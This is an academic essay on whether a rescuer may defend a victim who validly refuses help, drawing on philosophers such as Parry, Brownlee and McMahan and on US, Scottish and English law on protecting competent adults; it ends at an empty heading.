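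Parry gives three replies to Lazar's argument. The first is that a refusal could be a new consideration against intervening, which defeats the reason to save a life without making the life less valuable. Nobody then has to claim that the refusal destroys the life's value. Parry uses "defeat" to cover both outweighing a reason and excluding it. This answers Lazar's argument as Parry presents it, because a reason to save the life can still exist when it is defeated.

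Parry then argues that Lazar has confused whom a reason applies to with what can defeat it. An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone, but an owner's decision might still override it. A great painting may be valuable to everybody, but its owner still decides what happens to it. The example is imperfect, since many people think that the owner of a Rembrandt may not burn it. But they would probably agree that a stranger may not move it to a better-lit room without the owner's permission.

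The third reply is the most persuasive. A patient will die without a blood transfusion that his doctor could give easily and safely, but he competently refuses it because it would violate his deep religious commitments. Almost everyone agrees that the doctor may not give it to him. But his life is as valuable as the pacifist's, and by Lazar's reasoning its value should permit the doctor to save it. The transfusion should even be easier to justify than the pacifist's rescue, because the doctor does not have to kill anybody. Parry concludes that Lazar's argument would allow people to interfere with one another's choices whenever the interference did more good than harm to the person concerned.

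Lazar could answer that a transfusion invades the patient's body, while the shot leaves the pacifist's body alone. That difference is real, but relying on it brings back the problem of the scratch. Lazar would also be giving up the general argument by conceding that the value of a life does not always permit others to save it, and that the person whose life it is can sometimes forbid them to. The remaining disagreement would be about how far that control extends beyond the person's body.

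### Whether liability could justify the killing by itself

Bowen uses Jeff McMahan's work to raise an objection to the first step of Parry's argument. McMahan distinguishes liability from desert. If a criminal deserves to suffer, his suffering is an end in itself, but a liable person may be harmed only as a means to some further goal, such as saving his victim. On this view, nobody is liable to a harm unless there is enough reason to inflict it. But if having enough reason is already part of what "liable" means, the attacker's liability is enough to justify shooting him. The rescuer would need no separate reason, so there would be none for the victim's refusal to remove.

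Bowen replies that an excluded reason still exists. Shooting the attacker would save the pacifist whether or not the rescuer may count that in favour of shooting. The harm would therefore still serve a goal, as liability requires. To show that a rescuer may nonetheless be forbidden to shoot a liable attacker, Bowen changes Collateral Damage so that saving the woman would kill the bystander instead of breaking his arm. The attacker is just as liable, and his death would still save her. But the rescuer may not kill the bystander to save her, so the attacker's liability does not justify shooting him.

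The comparison is inexact because the bystander's death outweighs the reason to save the woman, whereas the pacifist's refusal makes the reason to save him inadmissible. But Bowen needs only one case in which shooting a liable attacker is still wrong, and the bystander case is one.

Someone who wanted to keep McMahan's conception could say instead that a valid refusal cancels the attacker's liability. McMahan finds it obvious that the rescuer should not shoot in cases like the lift, so he would need either this answer or something like Bowen's. But if the refusal cancelled the liability, the man with the saw would, strangely, regain his right not to be shot because his victim is a pacifist, and he might even be entitled to shoot back at the rescuer. It is more plausible that the refusal protects him without giving him any rights.

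### Weighing a refusal instead

van Oosterum's main criticism is that Parry's power is too strong. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson about Tom, a young adult who has suffered an ordinary disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted or seeing someone else adopt the rabbit he had picked out at a shelter. Tom feels cheated by the world and intends to kill himself to express it. He is neither mentally ill nor incompetent, he knows that he would probably change his mind, and he has told his friends to stop appealing to his well-being.

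Van Oosterum thinks that Tom's friends may stop him. The obvious reason for stopping him is his own good, but if his refusal is valid, it makes that reason inadmissible. If his friends cited something else, such as their own grief, they would no longer be acting paternalistically. Parry's account therefore seems to imply that paternalism towards someone who has validly refused is never justified, whereas most philosophers think that it is usually wrong but sometimes permissible.

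A comparison with promises does not help to justify defending Tom against his will. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you stopped to help someone hit by a car, you wrong your friend but do the right thing, since the injured person needs help. The corresponding reason for defending Tom would be to save his life, but he has excluded that as a reason.

Parry's best reply is probably that Tom's refusal is not valid, since Parry's version of the consent requirement is compatible with disregarding refusals made for silly reasons. But if friends may disregard a refusal because its reasons are too slight for what is at stake, they are still weighing Tom's reasons against his good when they decide whether his refusal is valid.

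According to van Oosterum, Parry has also suggested that a refusal might exclude only a certain amount or proportion of a person's well-being from the justification for defending them. Van Oosterum doubts that this differs much from setting a threshold beyond which others may interfere. It might also mean that the pacifist's refusal in the lift case doesn't remove the justification for defending him. He stands to lose the rest of his life, and if part of that loss still counted, it might be enough to justify shooting a liable attacker.

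Van Oosterum would weigh all the reasons together instead of letting a refusal exclude some of them. A person's good always counts in favour of helping him, his autonomy counts against interfering, and other facts can strengthen or weaken either reason. Tom has a great deal of life to lose, and his choice does not matter much even to him, so his friends may intervene. Refusing blood out of religious conviction is a more valuable use of a person's autonomy, so it counts more heavily against interfering.

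This approach could still forbid the shot in the lift. The pacifist's refusal expresses a deep commitment, as the religious patient's does, and the attacker's life still matters on Parry's own account. Together, the refusal and the attacker's life might outweigh the pacifist's life. A person could therefore reject the Power of Prudential Exclusion and still think the rescuer should not shoot.

Van Oosterum also finds it mysterious that a reason could belong to someone. A reason to save the pacifist is about him, but he does not own it. Parry could reply that people often control reasons without owning them. If you promise to help a friend move house and she releases you, she removes your reason to turn up. But that reason existed only because of your promise to her. The reason to save a man from a falling lift does not come from any agreement with him, so it is less clear that he can remove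 it.

The two approaches differ most over competent people who refuse for poor reasons. Suppose the man in the lift has no objection to violence but can't stand loud noises, so he tells the rescuer not to fire. Someone who weighs reasons can conclude that she may shoot, because an aversion to noise is trivial compared with his life. Parry can reach that conclusion only by denying that the refusal is valid.

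## Reasons for defence that a refusal does not remove

If the pacifist's refusal is valid, the rescuer cannot justify shooting the man with the saw by appealing to the pacifist's own good, but she may still have other reasons to shoot. Shooting would still prevent a murder and stop the attacker from becoming a murderer. It might save the next person he decides to kill, and if the pacifist has children, they would keep their father. Acting for one of these reasons would not be paternalistic. In *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, Parry compares the rescuer with a state that refuses to enforce an exploitative contract, an example from Seana Shiffrin. The state need not be protecting the person who signed from her own bad bargain, because it has a legitimate interest in staying out of exploitation. That interest may be enough to justify leaving a contract unenforced, but the rescuer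 needs a much stronger reason to kill someone.

### Preventing an injustice

Murder is unjust whatever its victim thinks about violence, so the rescuer might say that she is shooting to prevent an injustice. (Some criminal lawyers would add that she is upholding the legal order.) Cécile Fabre replies that justice also depends on who decides whether to bring it about, and that the victim is the right person to decide. If Fabre is correct, the pacifist's refusal can exclude preventing injustice as a reason to defend him, along with his own good.

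Her reply works well for small injustices. If a friend cheats you out of £50, you can let it go, and a stranger who makes him repay you takes over a decision that was yours. The reply is harder to accept for murder, which other people have their own reasons to want stopped. Parry doesn't rely on this reply. He assumes for the sake of argument that the victim has no control over reasons of justice, and argues that these reasons are still too weak to justify killing.

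Parry tests this with a case called Rock Rescue. Betty is walking below some cliffs when she sees two rocks falling. The wind has dislodged one, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A villain has pushed the other, which will kill a third person. Betty has a ray gun and time to vaporise only one rock. Parry thinks she should clearly vaporise the first, even though this means letting a murder succeed to prevent an accident that does slightly more harm. McMahan says of a similar choice that preferring to stop the murder would be "perverse". Even if each rock threatened only one life, Parry thinks it might be fairer for Betty to toss a coin than to save the murder victim automatically.

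Betty does not have to kill anyone, so her choice does not directly show what a rescuer may do to an attacker. But it does suggest a rough limit on how much the injustice of a murder matters. If that injustice matters less than one stranger's broken leg, then preventing it could justify killing the attacker only if his life counted for less than the stranger's leg. A liable attacker's life may count for less than an innocent person's, but probably not that much less, especially if he is only partly to blame.

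Frances Kamm agrees about the rocks but thinks that a rescuer may sometimes prevent a smaller unjust harm instead of a larger accidental one, provided that she stops the unjust act itself and not just its effects. Betty is too late for that, because the villain has already pushed. Parry finds the distinction odd, since it could make Betty's choice depend on whether she was also able to vaporise the stick that the villain was going to push with. The distinction matters here because the man outside the lift is still sawing, and shooting him would stop the act itself. But Kamm's claim is only about which harm to prevent, and justifying a killing would need a further argument.

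Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, disputes the verdict itself. She imagines a rescuer who can either prevent the rape of an unconscious woman who will never find out about it or prevent somebody else from losing a leg in an accident. She is certain that the rescuer should prevent the rape, even though only the lost leg would be a harm if harm had to be consciously experienced. But harm doesn't have to be experienced, because rape harms and wrongs the woman whether or not she learns of it, and the obvious reason to stop it is what the rescuer owes her. Brownlee's case therefore doesn't show that injustice carries much weight independently of its victim, and she claims only a draw with McMahan.

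Parry's second test, Poisoned Patient, varies the case of the religious patient who refuses blood. An enemy has poisoned him, so a transfusion would prevent a murder. The doctor could give it easily and safely, and the patient would never know. Parry thinks the poisoning makes the transfusion hardly any easier to justify. He argues that if preventing a murder cannot justify treating someone against his will, it can hardly justify killing an attacker against the victim's will.

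An anonymous associate editor who commented on the paper was less sure that the doctor would act wrongly. One reader's hesitation is slight evidence, but it matters because the argument rests almost entirely on intuition. The doctor, unlike the rescuer, also has to justify invading the patient's body, so Poisoned Patient is weaker evidence than Rock Rescue. In both cases the wrongdoer has already finished acting.

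### When a little force would be enough

Suppose the rescuer is close enough to wrench the saw out of the attacker's hand, and doing so would only sprain his wrist. Parry thinks she may be permitted to do it even though the pacifist has validly refused. Preventing a murder is a good enough reason to sprain a wrist, so she doesn't need to appeal to the pacifist's survival. Parry counts this as an advantage of his account, because a rule against spraining an attacker's wrist to prevent a murder would be hard to believe.

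The exception is awkward for Fabre. If the victim also controls the reasons of justice, the rescuer may not sprain the man's wrist for the sake of justice, and she must find another reason or let him keep sawing. Many people who would respect the refusal if the rescuer could only kill him would not respect it if she could stop him by spraining his wrist.

Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, describes a victim, Vicky, who refuses help from Robert, a passer-by. She may be a pacifist, may want to settle the matter herself, or may have had trouble with Robert before. Parry reports that many people think it would be wrong for Robert to defend her, but he does not say how serious the attack is or how much force Robert would use. Both matter for the exception. If her attacker means to kill her and a shove would prevent it, Robert may shove the attacker. There is much less injustice to prevent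 if the attacker means only to slap her, and Vicky's wish to deal with it herself then seems a good enough reason for Robert to keep out.

The force must also be safe for the victim, but grabbing the saw might snap the cable. Bowen argues that rescuers should treat risks to people who have refused protection like risks to bystanders who gain nothing from the rescue, so the rescuer would need a lesser-evil justification for endangering the pacifist.

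Parry leaves open whether preventing many murders could justify harming the attacker more than preventing one would. An attacker might be about to kill a hundred people, each of whom has validly refused defence. If preventing one murder justifies spraining his wrist, preventing two might justify breaking it, and preventing all hundred might justify killing him. Parry is willing to consider this but says it depends on very difficult questions about how harms and injustices combine.

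Small reasons do not always add up to a large one. Many people think that no number of cured headaches could justify killing someone, and an opponent could say the same about injustices once the victims have excluded their own good as a reason for defending them. If the reasons do add up, it is strange that one pacifist's refusal could stop a rescuer from killing when the same refusal from a hundred pacifists could not. But it would also be strange for the rescuer to let a hundred murders happen without feeling that the number made a difference.

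### Stopping the attacker for his own sake

Another possible reason to sprain the attacker's wrist is that it would be good for him, and Brownlee thinks this reason is much stronger than philosophers have supposed. Her argument starts from a link between a person's moral goodness and his well-being. She borrows an example from Philippa Foot about Frederick and Rosemary West, who murdered and abused people for years, including their own children. Someone who unknowingly helped them continue undetected would not have benefited them, even though they would have got what they wanted.

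If committing a murder is that bad for the murderer, then someone about to commit one is in serious need of help. He also faces prison and perhaps a lifetime of remorse. Brownlee holds that people have a duty to help those in need when doing so isn't too burdensome, and that even a fully culpable attacker keeps his claim to this help. He forfeits only his right not to be subjected to the force needed to stop him.

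Brownlee concludes that both the victim and the rescuer have a duty to stop the attacker if they can do so without killing or disabling him, though other considerations can outweigh it. In one of her cases, Ali is suicidal and lets Bo kill her when she could easily have fought him off. Brownlee thinks Ali wrongs Bo by letting him become the instrument of her death. Carl, a bystander, has the same duty to stop Bo. He owes it to Bo, so Ali's wish to die does not excuse him, and a refusal from her would not release him either.

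Brownlee makes a weaker claim about lethal or disabling force. She thinks a rescuer is morally "warranted" in using it for the attacker's sake but is never required to use it for that reason, because it would be too demanding to make people become killers for the good of the person they kill. By her definition, an act can be warranted by genuine moral reasons even when other reasons outweigh them. A rescuer could therefore be warranted in shooting an attacker for the attacker's own sake and still be wrong to shoot him.

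It is hard to see how killing an attacker could help him. Brownlee answers that euthanasia can help the person who dies, and that dying while fighting an epidemic may not make a doctor's life less successful. She also recalls a scene from the film *Gandhi* in which a man confesses that he killed a child to avenge his son, and she suggests that killing him before he did so would have been a kindness. But Gandhi tells the man to adopt an orphan from the other side and raise him in the child's own religion, and the man breaks down in gratitude, which he can do only because nobody shot him. Brownlee accepts that lethal force removes the chance to repent and make amends, which seems a strong reason to doubt that it is good for the attacker.

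Brownlee's case against respecting the pacifist's refusal has a similar difficulty. Dawn, an absolute pacifist, tells Fran, a bystander, not to kill Hon, who is attacking Dawn in a fit of rage. Brownlee says that Dawn should care as much about Hon's killing her as about Fran's killing Hon. That would make the two killings equally bad, so Fran would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Brownlee adds that Hon will carry a double guilt if he learns that Dawn died to spare him. Perhaps he will, but most people in his position would surely rather feel guilty than die.

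Appealing to the attacker's own good when the force is minor also raises a problem. If the pacifist can forbid others to justify their actions by the benefit to him, presumably the attacker can too, and he is unlikely to want to be stopped. Brownlee replies that respect for the attacker's autonomy doesn't matter here because he has no right to attack. That explains why the rescuer may stop him, but not why she may do so for *his* sake. A better answer is that a man in a murderous rage cannot validly refuse. This doesn't apply to an attacker who has thought it over calmly, and in his case the rescuer would do better to justify the force as a way to prevent the murder.

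Brownlee also thinks that people who stand by during a murder are complicit in it, which would give the rescuer a reason of her own to act. But someone who steps back at the victim's request is not siding with the attacker. A rescuer worried about complicity can shout, call the police or wrench away the saw without killing anybody.

### The people the attacker may hurt next

The man with the saw hates one particular person and might never attack anyone else. Suppose instead that he plans to kill five neighbours, starting with the pacifist, and that the other four have not refused help. If shooting the attacker now is the only way to save those four, the rescuer may shoot. The pacifist cannot forbid it, because his refusal rules out only his own protection as a reason to shoot. The same would be true if someone else in the lift wanted to live. Parry reports that Fabre gives an individual victim's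 refusal little or no weight when an attacker threatens several people one after another.

In real cases, the rescuer usually has to guess whether an attacker will kill again. If each attacker has a one in ten chance of doing so, killing ten of them would save one future victim on average. The rescuer can't add the ten current victims to the number saved if they have all refused protection. It is also doubtful whether an attacker is liable to be killed for a later murder that he will probably never attempt.

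Even when the danger is real, the necessity requirement makes it difficult to justify shooting an attacker to protect future victims. If the police can arrest him tonight, a rescuer doesn't need to shoot him today to protect someone he may attack next month. Protecting future victims is therefore a reason for lethal force mainly when the attacker will strike again at once or is likely to escape.

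Deterrence is a weaker reason for overriding a refusal. Nearly every successful defence could be said to discourage other people from murder, so if that were enough, a refusal would almost never make any difference. The rescuer would also be killing the attacker partly as a warning to others. Victor Tadros has suggested that victims of crime may have a duty to authorise punishment in order to protect future victims. Punishment is at least better suited to this than defensive killing, because it comes after the attack, when there is time to establish what the attacker did and how dangerous he is.

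### People who depend on the victim

If the pacifist has a small daughter, his death will be a disaster for her. Her father can give up his own claim to rescue, but it is not obvious that he can give up her interest in having a father. Brownlee points out that losing a father to murder is very different from losing him in an accident, and she counts the harm to both families among the reasons to prevent murders.

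The daughter's loss seems more than enough to justify spraining the attacker's wrist. Whether it could justify killing him is less clear. Parry assumes that a kidnapper is liable to lethal force for locking someone up for six months. People who accept this can't easily dismiss the idea that the daughter's loss could justify killing, since a childhood without her father may be worse for her than six months in a basement would be for an adult. But the attacker may have a daughter too. Shooting him would then leave one innocent child without a father to spare another, and it's hard to see how the children's interests could settle the matter.

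People also let parents take serious risks. A father may join the fire service or go climbing, even though his children would suffer terribly if he died. If Benny had children who wanted him to live an extra year, that alone would not have justified Sally in locking him in his house to keep him out of a dangerous medical study. But the pacifist's daughter will lose far more than a year with her father. If he is her only parent and nobody else can look after her, her claim is about as strong as a dependant's claim can be. If her mother is alive and other relatives are willing to help, they can meet some of her needs without anyone being killed, though they can't replace him.

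### Office-holders who cannot decline protection

American law treats the public as having something like a dependant's interest in the safety of a few people. Section 3056 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code authorises the Secret Service to protect eight groups. The first is the President, the Vice President or whoever is next in line, and the President-elect and Vice President-elect. The other seven include their families, former Presidents, visiting heads of state and major candidates. The section allows people in those seven groups to decline protection, but does not give the first group that option. A copy of the Code checked for updates in August 2025 has the same wording.

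Congress arrived at this gradually. According to the notes to the statute, a 1962 law removed the need for the Vice President to request protection, and a 1965 law gave former Presidents protection unless they declined it. The 1976 version let the families of the Vice President, the President-elect and the Vice President-elect decline protection, but not the President or his family. The present section also lets the President's family decline.

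The section doesn't give a reason for the rule, but the President's own good is a poor explanation. He can refuse protection from the day he leaves office, although his life is worth as much to him as it was the day before and many of the same people may want to kill him. His death would, however, disrupt the government less. The risk of disruption also explains why the rule covers a President-elect, who is about to gain presidential powers.

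Public harm doesn't fully explain who may decline protection. A leading candidate and a President's daughter can both decline it, even though the candidate's murder could wreck an election and a kidnapper could use the daughter to put pressure on the President. The law seems to withhold that choice only from holders of the highest offices, not from everyone whose death would endanger the country. That is probably wise, because a rule based on usefulness would give surgeons and scientists less control over their own protection than people society could more easily spare.

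A President has also chosen to seek an office that comes with guards, so he may have agreed to protection in advance, which the pacifist in the lift never did. And the rule covers only whether he can send his guards away. If he told them not to shoot an attacker, the public's interest might still justify their shooting, but the public would need an interest in this particular killing, and tackling the attacker would serve that interest just as well if it worked.

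The table compares how much force each reason could justify without any appeal to the victim's own good.

| Reason | Force it could support alone | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing one murder as an injustice | Minor force, such as a sprained wrist | The force must not endanger the victim. Fabre would let the victim exclude this reason too. |
| Preventing many refused murders | Possibly lethal force | It depends on whether injustices add up, which Parry leaves open. |
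| The attacker's own good | Minor force. Brownlee also finds a weaker "warrant" for lethal force. | The attacker may refuse the benefit, and killing him ends any chance to repent. |
| Future victims | Lethal force if he will almost certainly kill people who have not refused | A later arrest will often protect them. |
| Dependants | Minor force, and perhaps more for a child with no other carer | Parents may take other risks with their lives, and the attacker may have dependants too. |
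| The public's need for an office-holder | Lethal force if the death would do grave and widespread harm | It applies to very few people, who may have accepted protection by taking office. |

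## When a refusal is valid

A rescuer needs reasons like these only if the victim's refusal is valid. If it is invalid, she can rely on the simplest reason for shooting, that the victim will otherwise die. Parry stipulates that the man in the lift is informed, rational and free from coercion. A real rescuer has to find out whether these conditions hold, sometimes while the attacker is standing next to the victim.

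*Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* leaves open exactly which refusals are valid, but it distinguishes conditions on how a person reaches a decision, such as competence, information and freedom from pressure, from conditions on what she decides. (Parry considers separately whether duties to other victims could invalidate a refusal, which matters only for groups.)

### Competence, information and pressure

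A competent victim understands that she is under attack and what help is available, and can weigh her options well enough to choose. A diagnosis does not settle whether she can do this. In *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council v FH & Ors* (2024), FH was an 81-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease and a history of strokes, whose husband abused her. Mr Justice Cobb had "no real doubt" that she could decide where to live and whom to see.

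A healthy adult can also lose competence temporarily. In *Re T*, an English case about a refused blood transfusion, the Court of Appeal accepted that shock, fatigue, pain or drugs can make a refusal invalid. A blow to the head from an attacker may likewise leave a victim unable to give a valid refusal.

The victim must also know what she is refusing. If the man in the lift thinks the person on the roof is a repairman, his "leave him alone" has no bearing on whether anyone may stop a murder. The obvious remedy is to tell him. Mr Justice Munby took a similar approach in *Re SA* (2005), which concerned a deaf eighteen-year-old woman whose parents might arrange a marriage for her. She had the capacity to marry but communicated only in British Sign Language, which her parents could not use. The judge required them to make any arrangements through sign language, so that she would understand a particular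 marriage before agreeing to it.

Freedom from pressure is harder to define for defence than for medicine or marriage. The pacifist is under extreme pressure, since somebody is trying to kill him. If that alone invalidated a refusal, no victim could ever validly refuse. Validity depends instead on how the threat affects the victim's decision. The pacifist would refuse to have any attacker killed, so the man with the saw prompts his refusal but is not the reason for it. The threat is the reason when a hostage tells the police to go away because there is a gun in her back.

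### Whether the victim's reasons have to be good

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), argues that if a person's choice is voluntary enough, others may not interfere for her own good, however foolish the choice is. His test of voluntariness covers competence, information and pressure, and becomes stricter as the possible harm becomes graver and harder to reverse. He would not ask whether pacifism is true, though a strange reason can still be evidence that a choice is not voluntary enough. If a man says he would rather die than hear a loud noise, a rescuer should suspect that he is confused, but Feinberg would let him refuse if he turns out to be clear-headed.

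Parry cites three other philosophers who would also judge the content of the choice. Richard Arneson allows interference even with a fully voluntary choice if the person would lose a great deal for very little. Peter de Marneffe puts more weight on how important the choice is to a person's control over her own life. Danny Scoccia is more concerned with whether the choice reflects values the person really holds.

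The man who can't stand noise would probably fail all three tests. The pacifist does much better because his refusal expresses a conviction he has lived by, which should satisfy Scoccia, and because few choices matter more to a person's control over his life than whether others may kill for him. Arneson's approach is less favourable to him because he stands to lose decades of life. Even so, Parry notes that Scoccia, who defends some paternalism towards competent adults, would think it a serious objection to his own view if it allowed a doctor to force a blood transfusion on a religious patient.

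The hardest cases for Feinberg are refusals made for immoral reasons, as when a man would rather die than have a foreigner save him. Even this refusal deserves respect, because the man is giving up his own life, and his contempt for the rescuer doesn't give her authority over it. Feinberg's test also seems safer in an emergency. A rescuer who judges the victim's reasons can easily mistake her disapproval for evidence that his refusal is invalid, and she will have no time to check.

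### When the attacker has caused the refusal

An attacker, unlike an illness, can make his victim refuse help, and he benefits when she does. Suppose a gunman orders a hostage to tell the officer at the door that everything is fine. Her words don't bind the officer, because they don't express what she wants from him. A useful test is what she would tell him in private. If she would beg him to come in, he may treat her refusal as invalid. He can still learn from it, though. She may be sending him away because she believes the gunman will shoot when the door opens, and if she is right, a clumsy rescue would kill her.

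A different hostage might secretly text the same officer and ask him to stay outside. She has watched the gunman for six hours and thinks he will let her go if nobody provokes him. The gunman has caused this refusal too, since without him there would be no rescue to refuse, but it is valid if she understands her situation. She can still choose between the dangers he has left her, just as a woman poisoned by an enemy can choose between two risky antidotes. If the officer knows that the gun is a replica but has no way to tell her, her refusal rests on a mistake and carries much less weight.

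A hostage's refusal of rescue may be valid even if it was obtained by threats. The rule against extorted consent stops a wrongdoer from benefiting from his own threats, so a robber cannot keep a wallet on the ground that his victim handed it over. The hostage, however, is refusing help from an officer who has threatened nobody. She is the person who could complain about an unwanted rescue, so the officer needs to know whether the refusal is really hers.

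Asking in private works less well after years of control. A woman whose husband reads her messages and decides who may visit her may sincerely refuse help even when he is a hundred miles away. A defender can ask whether she is now able to treat accepting help as a real option, and a few days away from him, with someone to talk to, may show whether she is. Asking what she would want if she had never met him is less useful, because long marriages change people in good ways as well as bad, and that woman would be a different person.

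A victim may refuse protection because she depends on her attacker, even if nobody has influenced her decision. In 2021 FH relied on her husband to help her wash, dress, eat and use the toilet. A victim in her position may refuse because she would lose her carer, and that can be a clear-headed rejection of a poor offer. She may answer differently if the rescuer can provide care as well as safety. If he cannot, he has little reason to call her refusal invalid just because all her options are bad. He has more reason to do so if the attacker created the dependence by taking her money or driving away her friends, since that is a form of control.

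Real refusals often mix these causes. Cobb's 2021 judgment in the case records that FH once agreed to a stay in respite care, then changed her mind because her husband, who was said to have cancer, would have to face it alone. Her change of mind could have come from love or from years of control, and a stranger probably couldn't tell which from a single conversation.

### The Scottish test of undue pressure

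Under section 35 of the *Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007*, a sheriff (a Scottish judge) must not make a protection order for an adult at risk of harm if he knows that she has refused consent. These orders allow a council to assess her, move her to safety or keep someone away from her. Nobody may carry out an order if they know that she has refused the action involved.

The sheriff or the person carrying out the order may ignore her refusal only if he reasonably believes that she has come under undue pressure to refuse and that no reasonable step she would consent to could protect her from the harm. If a mother refuses to have her son banned from the house but would accept daily visits from a carer that would keep her safe, the sheriff cannot ban him against her will. Under the Act, her wishes therefore still carry some weight after the sheriff has concluded that she refused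 because of pressure. As in Parry's version of the consent requirement, only a refusal counts against an order, so her silence does not prevent one.

The section gives an example of undue pressure that requires no threat or persuasion. A sheriff may find undue pressure if the adult trusts the person harming her and would consent to protection if she did not trust them. This makes sense for a mother who insists that her son would never really hurt her, because her trust keeps her from seeing the danger. It makes less sense for someone who sees the danger and accepts it out of love, like the father in the lift, who can see his son sawing through the cable. He no longer trusts his son, so the example does not seem to cover his refusal.

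Courts could easily lose sight of that difference. The Scottish Government's Code of Practice on the Act lists parents and children, siblings, partners and friends as the most obvious relationships of trust. Those are also the people for whose sake someone is most likely to refuse protection. If a sheriff inferred trust from the relationship and then asked whether the adult would accept protection against a stranger who did the same things, almost every refusal made out of love would fail. The sheriff can avoid that result because the Act allows him to find undue pressure in these circumstances but does not require it.

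The Act never allows a council officer or health professional to override a person's refusal to be interviewed or medically examined. A court might therefore ban the son from the house while his mother declines to discuss him with anyone. The Act thus protects her refusal to be interviewed or examined more strongly than her wishes about what others do to her son. This protection also makes undue pressure harder to detect, since a controlling relative can tell her to refuse the interview too.

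### *DL v A Local Authority* and adults with capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers people who cannot make a decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so it does not protect someone whose mind works normally but whose relative is controlling her. The High Court has an older power (its inherent jurisdiction) to act where no statute applies. In *DL*, the court had to decide whether this power still covered such a person.

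Mrs Justice Theis (2011) was the first judge to hear *A Local Authority v DL & Ors*. DL, a man in his fifties, had shared a house with his parents, aged 85 and 90, for about fifty years. The council alleged that he assaulted and threatened them, controlled their movements and visitors, and was trying to make his father sign over the house. DL denied most of this, and the court assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether it had the power to act. It also assumed that both parents had mental capacity. His mother wanted to preserve her relationship with him and did not want any proceedings against him.

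An independent social worker who visited the home could not give a simple answer on whether DL's parents were free or controlled. He concluded that DL's influence had compromised or prevented their ability to make balanced decisions. But he also found that the mother could give instructions reflecting her own wishes, though her son influenced them, and that the father had resisted some of the pressure. The social worker had not been able to interview DL.

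DL argued that an adult with capacity may choose to live in a risky or exploitative home, and that a court would undermine her autonomy by interfering. 39 Essex Chambers' summary, *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), explains why the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice McFarlane thought that the inherent jurisdiction could restore the autonomy of people who had been unable to choose freely because of constraint, coercion or undue influence. Lord Justice Davis warned councils that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that courts may not intervene merely because most people would think a decision unwise. Both judges focused on how a person reaches her decision, which puts them closer to Feinberg than to Arneson.

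The court favoured orders that help a person to decide over orders that decide for her. 39 Essex Chambers compares this to giving diners who cannot read a Japanese menu an interpreter, rather than having a judge choose their meal. But Lord Justice McFarlane declined to limit the power to temporary orders that give someone space to think, so *DL* leaves unclear what should happen if she has had that space and still refuses.

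Some of the temporary orders in *DL* could be justified with little appeal to the parents' own good. They barred the son from assaulting or threatening his parents and from keeping their friends away, none of which he had a right to do. An order of this kind, like wrenching the saw from the attacker's hand, imposes so little on the attacker that preventing the injustice may be enough to justify it. An order removing the son from the house would have been harder to justify, because it would also have taken away something his mother wanted.

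The problem is clearer in FH's case. In April 2021 the judge, Cobb, held an emergency telephone hearing after listening to a recording of FH's husband abusing her when she had apparently fallen out of bed. FH told her lawyer that her husband had hit her, though not hard, that she had a mind of her own and that she wanted to go home. Cobb ordered that she go from hospital to a care home for the immediate future and allowed modest restraint if needed to get her there. Her husband could visit, and the council was to assess what would make a return home possible.

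That order is fairly easy to defend as a temporary measure, but the final order in March 2024 is harder to defend on that ground. By then FH was living in a care home, and the order prevented her husband from taking her away or seeing her without supervision. She told the judge that she loved her husband and found the supervision intrusive, although she accepted that she was vulnerable and her lawyers agreed to the order. Staff had recently had to intervene to stop her husband abusing her. The judge relied mainly on that danger and on her best interests, and said little about whether her husband's influence explained her wish to see him alone. If that wish was her own, then on Parry's argument the court could not justify the supervision by its benefit to her.

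Pritchard-Jones's *'Palm Tree Justice'* argues that judges since *DL* have used the power inconsistently. It finds confusion about when the power applies, what it is for and how judges decide what to order. Dunn, Clare and Holland's *To empower or to protect?* (2008) had already criticised the courts for extending protection beyond adults who lack capacity to adults they consider vulnerable. FH's case gives these critics some support, because a court that begins by protecting a person's ability to choose can end up protecting her welfare without saying that its purpose has changed.

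### When there is no time to ask

Suppose the rescuer reaches the lift with ten seconds left on the cable, and the man inside cannot hear her. Since she has no sign of a refusal, she may presume that he wants to live, and she may shoot. But suppose she knows that he is a committed pacifist who has never told anyone what to do in such a case. Parry's wording of the consent requirement lets her shoot. Bowen's requires her to consider the evidence that he would have refused, and it handles this case better. The evidence has to be about the man himself, though. A badge from a peace march is weak evidence, because many people who oppose war would be glad to be saved from a murderer.

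An earlier declaration can bind a rescuer only if it instructs other people. "I will never use violence" commits only the speaker, whereas "Nobody is to kill anyone to save my life" instructs rescuers and shows that the speaker has considered dying. The Mental Capacity Act requires an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment to be in a signed and witnessed document stating that it applies even if life is at risk. A rescuer in the street cannot insist on a witness, but she can reasonably look for an equally clear statement that the refusal applies even if the victim might die.

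Declarations also go out of date. If a man signed one as a student but now keeps a pistol by his bed, the pistol is good evidence that he no longer means it. The Scottish Human Rights Commission, in its guide to the Scottish Act, says that anyone using the Act must consider an adult's past and present wishes, among other things. This doesn't settle what to do when those wishes conflict.

Suppose the pacifist gave clear instructions last week but screams for help as the cable starts to fray. His scream should count as withdrawing his refusal, even if he is panicking and his earlier judgement was calmer. It should be much easier to withdraw a refusal of rescue than to make one, because the rescuer doesn't need his considered consent to the shot, only the absence of a valid refusal.

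A rescuer who doubts that a refusal is valid can sometimes intervene briefly to check. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man presumably does not want to fall into the river. Feinberg similarly allows temporary interference to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. In *Re SA*, an English court accepted that a judge can make temporary orders while someone investigates whether an adult is able to choose freely. According to Garden Court Chambers' *A Local Authority v BF*, a note on a 2018 appeal, an emergency order can deprive an adult of her liberty even if she has capacity.

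An intervention to check a refusal has to be reversible, and the rescuer has to use the time to check. Holding the attacker back for five minutes while she talks to the victim alone would qualify, but keeping the victim somewhere safe for months without asking what he wants would not. Shooting the attacker would not qualify either, because his death can't be undone if the victim meant what he said. But standing aside until the cable snaps is just as irreversible. If the rescuer's only means of intervening is a rifle, she has no temporary option and has to act on her best guess.

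### Which mistake is worse

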